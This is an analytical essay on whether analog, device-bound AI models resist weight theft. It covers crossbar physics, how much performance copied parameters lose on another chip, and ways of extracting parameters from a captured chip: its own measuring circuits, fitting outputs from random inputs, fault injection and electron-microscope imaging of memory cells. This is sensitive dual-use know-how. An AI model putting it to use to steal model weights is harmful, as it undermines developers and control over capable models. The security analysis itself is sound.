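# Whether device-bound analog AI models resist theft and extraction

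## What device-bound models are and why they might be hard to steal

A device-bound model is a neural network whose parameters, or weights, give full performance only on the physical device that holds them. Parameters are the learned numbers that determine what a network computes. On an ordinary computer they sit in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Some analog computers instead represent each parameter by a physical quantity, such as how easily a memory cell passes current, and compute by letting currents flow through the cells. No two such devices leave the factory exactly alike, so a network that has adapted to one may work badly on another. Engineers have mostly regarded this as a nuisance, but it may also make models harder to steal, since a thief who copies the parameters may not get a working model.

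### How a crossbar computes

Running a neural network is mostly multiplying lists of inputs by tables of parameters. A conventional processor fetches the parameters from a separate memory, which takes much of the time and energy. In-memory computing avoids this by multiplying inside the memory. The usual circuit is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cells store the parameters as conductances (how easily each cell passes current). The inputs enter as voltages on the rows, and the outputs leave as currents at the ends of the columns.

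Two laws of physics do the arithmetic, as *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) sets out. By Ohm's law, a cell with conductance G under a voltage V passes a current of G times V, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet on a wire add up. The current at the foot of column j is therefore

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

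where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i crosses column j.

A grid of two rows and two columns shows the process. Realistic values come from *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026), which describes cells with conductances below 50 microsiemens (µS), read at 0.1 volts. In this example, the cells on the first row have conductances of 40 and 10 µS, and those on the second row have 20 and 30 µS. The first row receives 0.10 volts and the second receives 0.05 volts. The first column then collects 40 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.05 = 5.0 microamperes (µA), and the second collects 10 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.05 = 2.5 µA. The circuit produces both sums at once, and a larger grid would also produce all of its sums at once.

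A working chip also needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the column currents back into digital numbers. Parameters can be negative but conductance cannot, so designers commonly store each parameter as the difference between the conductances of two cells. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the two cells age together, so much of the ageing cancels out.

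These chips cannot yet hold large models. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Foundation Models* that the largest programmable crossbars hold about a million parameters in one array and fewer than 100 million on one chip, while the largest AI models have around a trillion. At that density, a trillion-parameter model would need more than ten thousand chips. Only small networks are therefore device-bound today, and any claim about device-bound frontier models concerns hardware that nobody has built yet.

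### Programming, read-back and drift

Setting a cell's conductance usually takes several tries. The controller sends an electrical pulse, measures the cell, compares the result with the target and sends a stronger or weaker pulse depending on the error. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), this loop ran until the measured value was within 0.25 µS of the target. Syed and colleagues programmed eighteen target levels, ten times each, to within 2 percent.

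This loop is called program-and-verify. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* that one can write a parameter accurately only if one can read it accurately. This matters for theft because a chip that its owner can program precisely must then contain, or connect to, circuitry that measures its cells precisely. Researchers routinely read chips back in the laboratory. In the 2019 experiments, they read the cells one by one through the chip's own converter, at intervals over a day, and then ran the network in ordinary software on those values.

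But the parameter values read from a chip depend on how they are measured. Filippeschi and colleagues estimated the parameters of a 16-by-16 array in four ways: driving one row at a time, driving all rows but one, applying random inputs, and applying tiny images of handwritten digits. The estimates differed because neighbouring rows disturb each other and the voltage drops in a heavily loaded column. The estimates from digit images predicted the chip's outputs best, with an error of about 3 percent of the signal. When the researchers added the two disturbances to their model of the circuit, the error fell to about 1.5 percent. They conclude that the "true" value of a parameter depends on context. To get the more accurate estimate, someone copying the chip would need a model of the circuit as well as the readings.

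Conductances also change after programming. In the phase-change cells of Syed and colleagues, drift is a progressive fall in conductance, and on top of it comes read noise, a random flicker around the resting value. The standard model of drift is a power law,

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu}$$

in which a larger exponent ν means faster drift. One version of their cells had a median exponent of 0.006. At that rate a cell would lose about 10 percent of its conductance between one second and one year after programming.

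Floating-gate cells, which hold a parameter as trapped electric charge, drift the other way. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) measured such cells over 60 days and found that the charge leaked and the current rose. They then simulated the effect on a small image classifier that starts at 93.7 percent accuracy. When they only re-estimated the statistics of each layer's outputs from a set of calibration images, accuracy after 60 days was 59.6 percent. When they also adjusted the read voltage, it was 91.4 percent. The voltage adjustment corrects the average leak, and the re-estimation makes up for much of the variation from cell to cell.

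Conductances drift, so a stolen list of them can stop accurately describing its device within weeks. The list may still be valuable, because a copy taken early records the parameters before most of the drift occurs, and the corrections that Brazzini and colleagues used require only the device and some calibration data.

### Mortal computation

A model becomes tied to one device when it learns its parameters on that device; drift alone would not have this effect. Suppose, in the two-by-two example, that the converter on the first column of device A reads 10 percent too high. Training on device A will adjust the conductances until the reading is correct, here to about 36.4 and 18.2 µS instead of 40 and 20. The column then passes 4.55 µA, and the converter reads 5.0. If the same conductances are copied perfectly to device B, whose converter reads 10 percent too low, the reading is 4.1, an error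 of 18 percent. In a deep network, such errors feed from each layer into the next. These numbers are invented, but Filippeschi and colleagues found that the amplifiers on different columns of one chip responded differently to the same nominal current.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on learning without the usual training algorithm. When a network learns to exploit unknown properties of its hardware, he wrote, its parameters are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", and the computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Hinton's motive was saving energy, not security. He argued that mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts (quoted in Wright et al.).

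By contrast, an ordinary digital model's parameters are stored in a file that runs on any suitable machine, because processors of a given type all carry out the same instructions with the same results. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file without changing the original and can run a hundred copies as easily as one.

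Kleiner turns this contrast into a definition. A computation is immortal if and only if it can be built from a class of reference computations by putting them in sequence and feeding the results of some into others. For a digital processor, the reference class is its instruction set, the list of operations that every chip of that type must perform. Every other computation is mortal. Kleiner acknowledges that this is a definition by exclusion. It leaves open what makes a computation mortal, and Kleiner offers two readings. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. On the ontic reading, it depends on properties of the hardware that no conventional program can express.

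If the epistemic reading is right, the model is protected by the thief's ignorance. A thief who learns that device A reads 10 percent high can multiply 36.4 and 18.2 by 1.1 and recover the portable values, 40 and 20. If the ontic reading is right, no amount of measurement would let a thief copy the model. Kleiner's proof, which concerns consciousness, counts everything that a conventional program can compute as immortal, so it excludes the epistemic reading. For crossbars, however, the epistemic reading seems to fit better. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical results according to which an analog machine that tolerates small disturbances computes nothing that a digital one could not. In principle, then, a thief who knew enough about device A could reproduce its behaviour in software. The theory does not settle how much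 the thief would need to know or how hard it would be to find out.

Ulmann and colleagues apply Hinton's term to crossbars. They write that because cells vary and programming is imperfect, a network can't be trained once and its parameters copied to other hardware. The owner has to train it, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it. This supports the idea of binding, but in a weaker form than Hinton's wording suggests. Parameters that lose accuracy on a second device may still be a valuable head start, and how much accuracy they lose varies widely with the design. An early sceptic, the pseudonymous forum author the gears to ascension (2023), thought that Hinton had overestimated the obstacle. The post, *Hinton*, suggests scanning the chip with equipment engineers use to examine processors, then training a separate AI system to convert the scan into settings for new hardware.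 This was a conjecture with no experiment behind it, but whether a device-bound model can be stolen does depend on whether its settings can be translated from one device to another.

### Who might steal a model, and what they might take

Thieves of AI models fall into four kinds, according to the access they start with. An outside spy, perhaps working for a state, breaks into the developer's networks remotely. An insider already has legitimate access to files, colleagues or machines. A user with query access can send the model inputs and see its outputs, usually for a fee. The fourth kind has bought, stolen or seized the device itself. Security planning for large AI data centres concentrates on spies and insiders. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* bases its threat model on highly capable nation-state actors and sophisticated insiders.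 Physical access is a bigger concern for analog chips, because engineers design many of them for phones, sensors and other equipment outside data centres.

Hardware security researchers classify attackers by their knowledge of a system and their access to it. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the system fully, a gray-box attacker as one who knows part of it, such as the hardware specifications but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs. It calls attackers local if they work on the hardware itself and remote if they work from a distance. A user is typically a remote black-box attacker, and an insider may be a white-box one. The captor is a local attacker who can also query the device as a user does, but without metering, because it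 is hard to count the queries that someone makes to a chip they own (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020, *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*).

These people may also want to take different things. The obvious target is the parameters. The policy research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that stealing them would give an attacker direct access to the product of a developer's whole investment, with almost no limits on abusing it. Digital models can offer ordinary opportunities for theft, since researchers sometimes keep parameters on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI.

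A thief may instead settle for a substitute model that behaves much like the victim's but has different parameters. One way to make one is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Another target is training know-how, meaning the methods, design choices and failed attempts that let a developer produce such a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) stresses that this knowledge is hard to lock away. It is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

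Finally, a thief could steal the machine itself. A device-bound model and its device are the same object, so a thief who takes the device in working order has the model's capability without copying anything. The machine hardly matters for a digital model, which can run equally well on another server.

### The security claim as an argument

People who see device binding as a protection against theft rely, often without spelling it out, on something like the following argument:

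(1) Parameters taken off the device are useless elsewhere.

(2) A thief who lacks usable parameters cannot get the capability.

(3) The device is harder to steal than a file.

Therefore the model resists theft.

Huang and colleagues gave an early version of premise (1). They noted that analog cells must store the parameters unencrypted, because the circuit cannot compute on encrypted values, and that many types of cell keep those values when the power is off. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, start from the same vulnerability. Huang and colleagues proposed to leave the parameters readable but tune them to the random errors of each chip's own converters, so that a thief who copied them to another chip would get poor results.

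Either premise can be false while the other is true. Suppose a device's parameters are worthless anywhere else, so premise (1) is true, but the device answers questions from the public. Premise (2) would then be false if a patient user could collect enough answers to train a substitute on entirely different hardware. It would also be false if a rival hired away the people who trained the model and had them train another. Conversely, premise (2) may well be true of a device that sits in a sealed instrument and emits one yes-or-no signal a day, too little for anyone to learn from, if no rival has the data or skill to train an equivalent. Premise (1) would still be false if someone could steal the model by opening the instrument, reading the cells and working out how to correct the values for a second chip.

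Huang and colleagues used separate defences against two kinds of theft, cloning a chip's parameters and copying its behaviour from recorded inputs and outputs. They tuned the parameters to the chip's converters to protect against cloning. This tuning doesn't stop a thief who records inputs and outputs, because that thief has the chip the parameters were tuned for. They therefore added a secret key, without which the chip gives wrong answers. They judged copying from inputs and outputs to be the easier attack, because anyone who holds the chip can run it but few people can probe its internal circuits.

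Premise (3) covers a case the other two leave out, in which a thief takes the whole device and so needs neither portable parameters nor a substitute. It compares stealing a device with stealing a file, and whether it is true depends on which device and which file. A rack of analog hardware in a guarded building is harder to remove than a file on a laptop, but a fingernail-sized chip in a consumer product may be easier to get than a file in a well-defended data centre. The premise also relies on the device's model not existing as a file. If the developer keeps a digital master copy for programming each device, a spy can steal that instead.

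## How tightly a model is tied to its device

Parameters copied off a device often perform badly elsewhere at first, but that alone doesn't make them useless there, as premise (1) says they are. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated running Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on analog chips without any adjustment. Its average score on four benchmarks fell from 74.4 to 27.0 percent, which is barely better than guessing because the benchmarks mostly offer four possible answers to each question. The researchers then raised the score to 72.2 percent without training any parameters. A thief who had the same parameters and knew the method could have done the same.

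### Transfer loss and recovery cost

Two quantities are needed to describe such a case. Transfer loss is the performance lost when someone copies parameters unchanged to another device. If a model scores P_A on the device it comes from and P_B on the new one, the transfer loss is P_A − P_B. Recovery cost is the data and computation needed to regain the original performance on the new device, compared with training from scratch:

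$$r = \frac{C_{\text{recover}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}$$

A thief cares mostly about r. If a model cost $100 million to train and r is 0.01, the stolen parameters save the thief $99 million, even if they produce gibberish when first loaded. "Non-transferable" should therefore mean that r is close to 1, so that stealing the parameters saves almost nothing. An experiment in which copied parameters fail on a second chip measures only the transfer loss and provides little evidence about r.

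The measure r depends on how complete a recovery the thief wants, because the last few points of performance may take more computing time to recover than all the others. It also leaves out the second device and the people who can operate it. For an unusual analog chip, these could be harder to get than computing time.

### What an error of 3 percent does

Transfer loss begins with small errors in each cell. Suppose every conductance on the second device differs from its intended value by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent. A column should compute the sum of the products w_i x_i, where w_i is a parameter and x_i an input. Its error is the sum of ε_i w_i x_i, where ε_i is the relative error of cell i. If the products have random signs, they partly cancel, and the average square of their sum is the sum of their squares. The same holds for the errors, except that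 each square carries an extra factor of 0.03². The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2}{0.03^2 \sum_i (w_i x_i)^2} = \frac{1}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}111$$

or about 30 decibels. For example, a column with 1,000 products of size 1 typically gives an output of about 32 and an error of about 1. A longer column has the same ratio. This is a mild disturbance, about as large as the error that Filippeschi and colleagues had when they predicted a chip's outputs from its measured parameters.

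Correlated errors can cause a much larger transfer loss, but they can also be easy to remove. Suppose that, in each pair of cells that stores a parameter, the second device reads the positive cell 3 percent high and the negative one 3 percent low, and that all the inputs are positive. The errors then have the same sign, so they add up instead of canceling. Each of the 1,000 products adds 0.03, for a total error of 30, which is about as large as the signal. But this error depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a thief could measure that relationship once and subtract the error from every later output.

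The problem is worse in deeper networks because errors build up across layers. If 40 layers each add an independent error of 3 percent and pass on earlier errors at the same strength, the final error is √40 × 3, or about 19 percent of the signal. If each layer also magnifies the incoming error by 10 percent, the final error is about three times the signal. Small differences in how much each layer magnifies errors therefore determine whether a copy works slightly worse or not at all.

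Language models have a further kind of depth, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and then read their own output. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, point out that such a model can't take back a token, so an error caused by the hardware affects everything that follows. Using noise measured on real silicon, they simulated language models that instead revise a whole passage repeatedly, and found that more rounds of revision narrowed the gap between noisy and clean hardware. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that the most sensitive parameters are those that compute queries, keys and values, which a language model uses to decide which earlier words to draw on. A thief with limited time could therefore benefit from correcting these parameters first.

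### Models with a master copy

How tightly a model is tied to its device depends largely on how its parameters got there. The tie is loosest when the developer trains the model in software and programs the result onto chips, because a digital master copy then exists. It is somewhat tighter if the developer then corrects the parameters for each chip's errors, and tighter still if the network learned its parameters on the device and no file ever held them. It is tightest when even the device's makers don't know its working structure.

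Nearly all of the larger analog models have a master copy. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes a speech model with 45 million parameters running on more than 140 million phase-change cells. In 2025, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reported a small language model with 7.1 million distinct parameters on a single chip. Its average accuracy over seven tasks was 1.8 percent below that of the software version. For models larger than these, the evidence comes from simulation. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* reported that earlier studies used language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. By November, Karfakis and Gupta had simulated one with 14 billion.

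Premise (1) fails for all of these models if the thief gets the master copy, because the thief can then program new chips from it or run it on an ordinary digital processor without analog errors.

The simulated losses also overstate how much chips differ from one another, because they are measured between a software model and an analog chip. Transfer loss, strictly defined, is measured between two devices. Part of the drop in Phi-4's score comes from the simulated chip's 6-bit converters, which can distinguish only 64 output levels and cut off anything outside their range. Every chip of that design, including the owner's, would have this problem.

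Karfakis and Gupta reduce the problem by rewriting the parameters before programming them. Suppose two columns would output 8 and 0. A converter serving both must cover values up to 8, so its steps are coarse. If the chip instead stores mixtures of the two columns' parameters, the outputs become (8 + 0)/√2 and (8 − 0)/√2, both about 5.7. The converter can then use a narrower range with finer steps, and a digital circuit undoes the mixing afterwards. The method also mixes the inputs in a similar way, subtracts each input's average, and restores its contribution digitally. The network is mathematically unchanged. The settings come from sample data and a general model of the memory cells, so nobody has to measure the individual chip. The extra work adds less than 1 percent to the operations needed to run the model.

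In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained the models, which takes more computation. Each language model first generated 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1 percent of the amount it had originally trained on. The researchers then used this text to train a copy to match the original's outputs, while adding random errors to the copy's parameters and clipping the largest parameters. For the larger model, training took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors. The method doesn't require the original training data, which a thief might not have.

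| Model | Study | Software (%) | Analog, unadjusted (%) | Analog, adjusted (%) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Karfakis and Gupta | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 | Rewriting the parameters |
| ViT-B/16, an image classifier | Karfakis and Gupta | 84.5 | 37.4 | 82.9 | Rewriting the parameters |
| Phi-3-mini, over 3 billion parameters | Büchel and colleagues | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 | Retraining |
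| Llama-3.2-1B, about 1 billion parameters | Büchel and colleagues | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 | Retraining |

The two studies assumed different chips and used different benchmarks, so the sizes of their losses aren't comparable. In both, however, recovering from the losses took very little effort. For image classifiers, *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* had already described a training method that left no appreciable loss when engineers moved the parameters to analog cells. Larger models don't seem to be more tightly bound to their devices either. With 6-bit or 8-bit converters, Karfakis and Gupta brought their two largest language models to within 4 points of the software versions, while the smallest ones kept larger gaps.

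A thief without the master copy could try to reconstruct it from a programmed chip. Suppose the thief can read the chip's conductances exactly, which may be difficult. The conductances still differ from the master copy by the chip's programming errors, say 3 percent, and programming a second chip adds another 3 percent. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 percent, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 30 to about 27 decibels. A network that already tolerates the first chip's errors would probably tolerate this increase too.

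### Models corrected for one chip

The step is larger if the owner has adjusted the parameters to one chip's particular errors, because those adjustments are wrong for any other chip. *The efficient implementation of a full convolutional neural network* describes a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and is built from memristors, which are cells whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to them earlier. The team trained the network in software, programmed the parameters onto arrays of 2,048 cells each, and then retrained only the last layer on the hardware. Accuracy was above 96 percent.

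This 2020 experiment also comes close to a test of moving a model between chips, since the team programmed the same image filters into three groups of cells. Before retraining, the error rates on the training images were 4.8, 6.4 and 5.9 percent. Retraining the last layer for each group lowered them to 2.9, 4.2 and 3.4 percent. Retraining with a tenth of the training data was enough for a large improvement. In a simulation of a much deeper network, the team used 1,500 images, or 3 percent of the training data, and reached an average accuracy of 92 percent.

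A last layer tuned to one group would presumably suit another group less well, though the team did not report swapping them. A thief who moved the whole network could expect to lose at least part of the improvement from retraining, perhaps two percentage points. The thief would need some labelled images and the same short retraining to recover it. The binding is weak because it covers only the correction, and most of what the network learned is in the filters, which work on all three groups.

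More recent methods for language models separate the correction from the rest of the model even more cleanly. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the original parameters fixed in the analog arrays and train a small set of additional ones, called adapters, to compensate for the hardware's errors. They simulated this for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026) also keep the analog parameters fixed and use light adapters outside the arrays. A thief who copied such a model to another chip could discard the old adapters and train new ones.

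Owners need easy corrections of this kind because their chips drift. The ALBERT chip lost about 5 percent of its accuracy to drift over 30 days, and recalibration reduced the loss to less than 1 percent. A chip that has drifted for a month is, in effect, a slightly different chip with the old parameters on it, so an owner who can easily correct for drift has much of what is needed to move the model to another chip.

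### Models that learn on the device

A model should be more tightly bound to its device when it learns all of its parameters in the hardware. Training then adapts every layer to the device's errors at once, and the owner has no file of parameters for anyone to steal. Engineers have built only small systems of this kind. One early multilayer network learned in an array of 128 by 64 memristors, and a later five-layer network learned to read handwritten digits. Büchel and colleagues consider analog in-memory hardware rather unsuitable for training, and see its main promise in running models trained elsewhere.

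On-device learning for language models has so far only been simulated. *ECRAM Switching-Curve-Aware Analog Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models* (2026) measured how a type of electrochemical memory cell responds to programming pulses, then used the measurements to simulate fine-tuning Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Pythia-70M is publicly available, so if someone fine-tuned it on a real device, only the fine-tuning would be bound to that device, and a thief could download the rest. The same would be true of any device-bound model that starts from a stolen or published digital one, and developers will be tempted to start that way because training from scratch is so expensive.

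A thief who had the conductances of a model trained entirely on its device could still load them into a second device and continue training there. How much training this would save depends on how much of each learned value serves the task and how much compensates for the first device's hardware. In the two-by-two example of the previous section, compensation changed the conductances by about 9 percent, so most of each value was still useful. A network could in principle depend much more on its hardware.

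### A circuit that nobody understood

The best-known example of such reliance is a 1996 experiment described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). It used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone with 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

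Thompson started with 50 random, computer-generated strings of 1,800 bits instead of a design. A program loaded each string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit for about five seconds. It kept the best string, produced 49 others by recombining and mutating the better ones, and repeated the process. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

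The circuit depended on the physics of its chip. Thompson found that he could hold many of the cells at a constant value without any effect, and that the working part of the circuit had only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a diagram of the logic would not show.

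Thompson then loaded the final 50 strings onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The string that was best in the old region lost about 7 percent of its score. Another came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. Those 100 generations were about 2.4 percent of the 4,100 in the original run. At five seconds per test, they amount to roughly seven hours of testing, compared with twelve days for the original run.

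Two regions of one chip may resemble each other more than two chips do, so the 7 percent loss may understate the loss on another chip. The circuit did perform worse on another chip of the same type, but there is no comparable figure for how much worse or for what it took to recover. A thief with only the winning string would have started from the 7 percent loss, without the other 49 strings to try. The task was also tiny compared with anything a modern network does.

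Still, the result counts against the idea that a device is safe from copying because nobody understands it. Thompson moved the circuit without understanding it, using only a copy of the bits, a second piece of hardware and a way to score the result. Someone who doesn't understand the mechanism can't calculate the correction, but can still find it by trial and error. A device with no settings to read or load, such as a block of material whose internal structure does the computing, would be much harder to copy. The thief would have no starting point on the second device and would have to imitate the first one's behaviour from the outside.

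### Impossible, or hard but finite?

Premise (1) could mean that copying the model is impossible in principle or, more weakly, that copying it is difficult but possible with enough engineering work.

The strong reading assumes that an exact continuous quantity could carry unlimited information. Ulmann and colleagues call such precision an unphysical idealisation, and the same objection applies to copying. A real device has to work despite read noise, drift and temperature changes, so nothing it does reliably can depend on details finer than these disturbances. If they vary its conductances by 1 percent from day to day, a copy accurate to 1 percent should perform about as well as the original does on another day.

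This reply is incomplete, because noise limits how precisely a thief must match each quantity but doesn't reduce the number of quantities. Besides the conductances, the copy has to reproduce the effects of the amplifiers, the converters and perhaps stray couplings like those in Thompson's circuit. In a device with a trillion parameters, the measurements alone might be a very large project. The obstacle would be cost, though, and costs usually fall once someone has a reason to reduce them.

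How hard it is to copy a model onto a second chip probably depends most on whether the thief can observe signals inside the device. In the chips that Karfakis and Gupta simulate, a converter digitises the output of every array. A thief who could record those numbers could send the same inputs through the corresponding array of the second chip and adjust it until the outputs agreed. Matching the arrays one at a time would keep errors from building up from layer to layer. In a device that stayed analog from input to final output, the thief would see only the combined effect of all the layers and would have to correct them together, which is much harder.

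The evidence so far favours the weaker reading. In the cases above, researchers regained most or all of the lost performance with a small fraction of the original effort. None of these cases involved a large model trained from scratch on its own device, because nobody has built one. Recovering such a model's performance might take about as much effort as the original training, but this is conjecture.

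### Tolerance makes models easier to move

Developers also have strong reasons to make recovery easy. Büchel and colleagues note that analog noise "varies across chips" and is hard to model during training, so they looked for a method that would work on many different chips. They tested each model with ten random sets of programming errors, in effect ten different chips. On a set of school mathematics problems, the unadjusted Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across the sets. The retrained version averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so its accuracy hardly depended on which chip it ran on.

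Retraining also made the model easier to run on digital hardware. When Büchel and colleagues rounded its parameters to 4 bits each, a common way to shrink a model for cheap digital processors, it averaged 66.6 percent on the benchmarks in the table, slightly more than on the simulated analog chip. A thief who stole these parameters could therefore run the model without an analog chip.

Thompson saw the dependence on one chip as a defect and proposed a similar remedy. The plan was to score each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. The original circuit gave some evidence that this could succeed, because it worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that occurred during the experiment and became unreliable outside it. A system tends to tolerate the kinds of variation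 present in its training, and these can include differences between chips.

An owner who wanted to tie a model tightly to its device would have to train it narrowly on that device. But the model would then also be fragile for its owner. Thompson's circuit began to make errors when a 60-watt bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C, and again when open windows cooled it to 23.5 °C. The owner would have to control the device's environment or recalibrate the device often, and would lose the model if the device broke.

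Selling many devices makes the conflict sharper. If each device has to learn from scratch, the owner pays the full training cost for every unit. If the owner can cheaply bring a new unit up to full performance using an old one's parameters, a thief with those parameters can do the same, unless the method depends on something the thief lacks, such as private training data or a secret key for each chip.

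## Reading parameters from a captured chip

Without a master copy to steal, a thief has to get the parameters off the chip. A thief who has captured the chip can try to read the cells with the circuits built for that purpose, or open the package and examine the cells directly. A less destructive option is to infer the cells' values from the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emission (its side channels). Depending on the method, the thief may get the parameters, exactly or roughly, or only the network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) or the data that someone else is feeding into it.

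### The chip's own measuring circuits

An insider who works where engineers program or test the chips can read the parameters most simply with the measuring circuitry used for programming, because the job already involves using it. This circuitry also gives a numerical value for every cell, which nobody appears to have obtained from a real analog chip with a microscope or a power meter.

Someone who can't read individual cells may still find their values by choosing the inputs to one crossbar and observing its outputs. With a voltage V on row i and zero volts on every other row, column j passes a current of G_ij times V, so dividing by V gives the conductance. But the column's converter is built for the combined current of many cells, and the current from one cell may be too small for it to measure. Suppose a column holds 1,000 parameters of +1 or −1 and the inputs are also +1 or −1. The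 output typically has a magnitude of about 32, and a 6-bit converter might cover the range from −96 to 96 in 64 steps of 3. A single cell contributes only +1 or −1, which is less than one step.

The thief can get around this by applying thousands of random inputs and calculating which parameters best fit all the outputs. Rounding to a step of 3 causes a typical error of 3/√12, or 0.87, in each output. Fitting N outputs reduces the error in each parameter to roughly 0.87/√N, which is about 0.009 for 10,000 inputs. The thief would then know each parameter to within about 1 percent. Filippeschi and colleagues used random inputs in a similar way for one of their four estimates of a chip's parameters.

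Owners can try to block this access. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, assume that an owner can restrict reading of the parameter memory and keep it separate from any program a user can run. An owner could also permanently disable the measuring circuits after programming the chip, but could not then reprogram cells that had drifted. The drift corrections of Brazzini and colleagues need less access. But if the calibration software can read a layer's inputs and outputs, a thief who takes control of that software can read them too, and the fitting method requires no other data.

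Locks on a chip's internal circuits can also fail. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks on Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a cheap digital microcontroller (a small processor for embedded devices) that the company had invited hackers to break. The attackers disturbed the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and laser light. Although it had dedicated protections against such attacks, they reactivated debugging ports that should have stayed off and gained access to sensitive data. The locks on an analog chip would probably be digital circuits of the same general kind.

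Reading can alter the cells, though probably too little to stop a thief. In *Thwarting Replication Attack against Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that reading and writing a memristor differ only in the strength or duration of the signal, so even a weak read can shift most types. In their idealised memristor model, conductance after t seconds at v volts is proportional to 1/√(32 − 15vt). A one-microsecond read at 0.5 volts changes the conductance by roughly one part in ten million. The 10,000 reads in the example above would change it by about 0.1 percent, and a million reads by about 14 percent. Real cells may be more easily altered than those in the model.

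### Imaging memory cells

If the thief can't read the parameters through the chip's own circuits, they can open the package and look at the memory cells. This has worked on several types of digital memory that people once considered safe. The easiest type is mask ROM, whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's physical structure. Video game enthusiasts now read large numbers of old mask ROMs, according to Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*.

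Flash memory seemed safer because it stores a bit as trapped electric charge, which leaves no visible mark. In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016) made the charge visible. They thinned the chip from the back until only a very thin insulating layer covered the charge, then scanned it with an electron beam. The trapped charge affects how many electrons reach the microscope's detector, so cells holding 0 and cells holding 1 differed in brightness. Preparation took about half a day, and imaging a 32-kilobyte memory would take roughly 8 minutes. The method worked on a microcontroller and a smart card chip whose cells had two transistors each. On a third chip, with single-transistor cells, they saw some variation in charge but couldn't easily tell 0 from 1.

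This result is relevant to analog chips with floating-gate cells, which also rely on trapped charge. In a companion paper, *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*, Courbon and colleagues noticed that some cells looked brighter than others, probably because they held different amounts of charge. They suggested that manufacturers could use the technique to map the charge in every transistor, and a thief would want much the same map of an analog chip.

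Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive attacked another supposedly safe type of memory, the antifuses in which the RP2350 stores its secret keys. An antifuse is an insulator until a high voltage breaks through a very thin layer and makes it conduct permanently. The break is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope, and one supplier had called the state of such cells "virtually impossible to detect".

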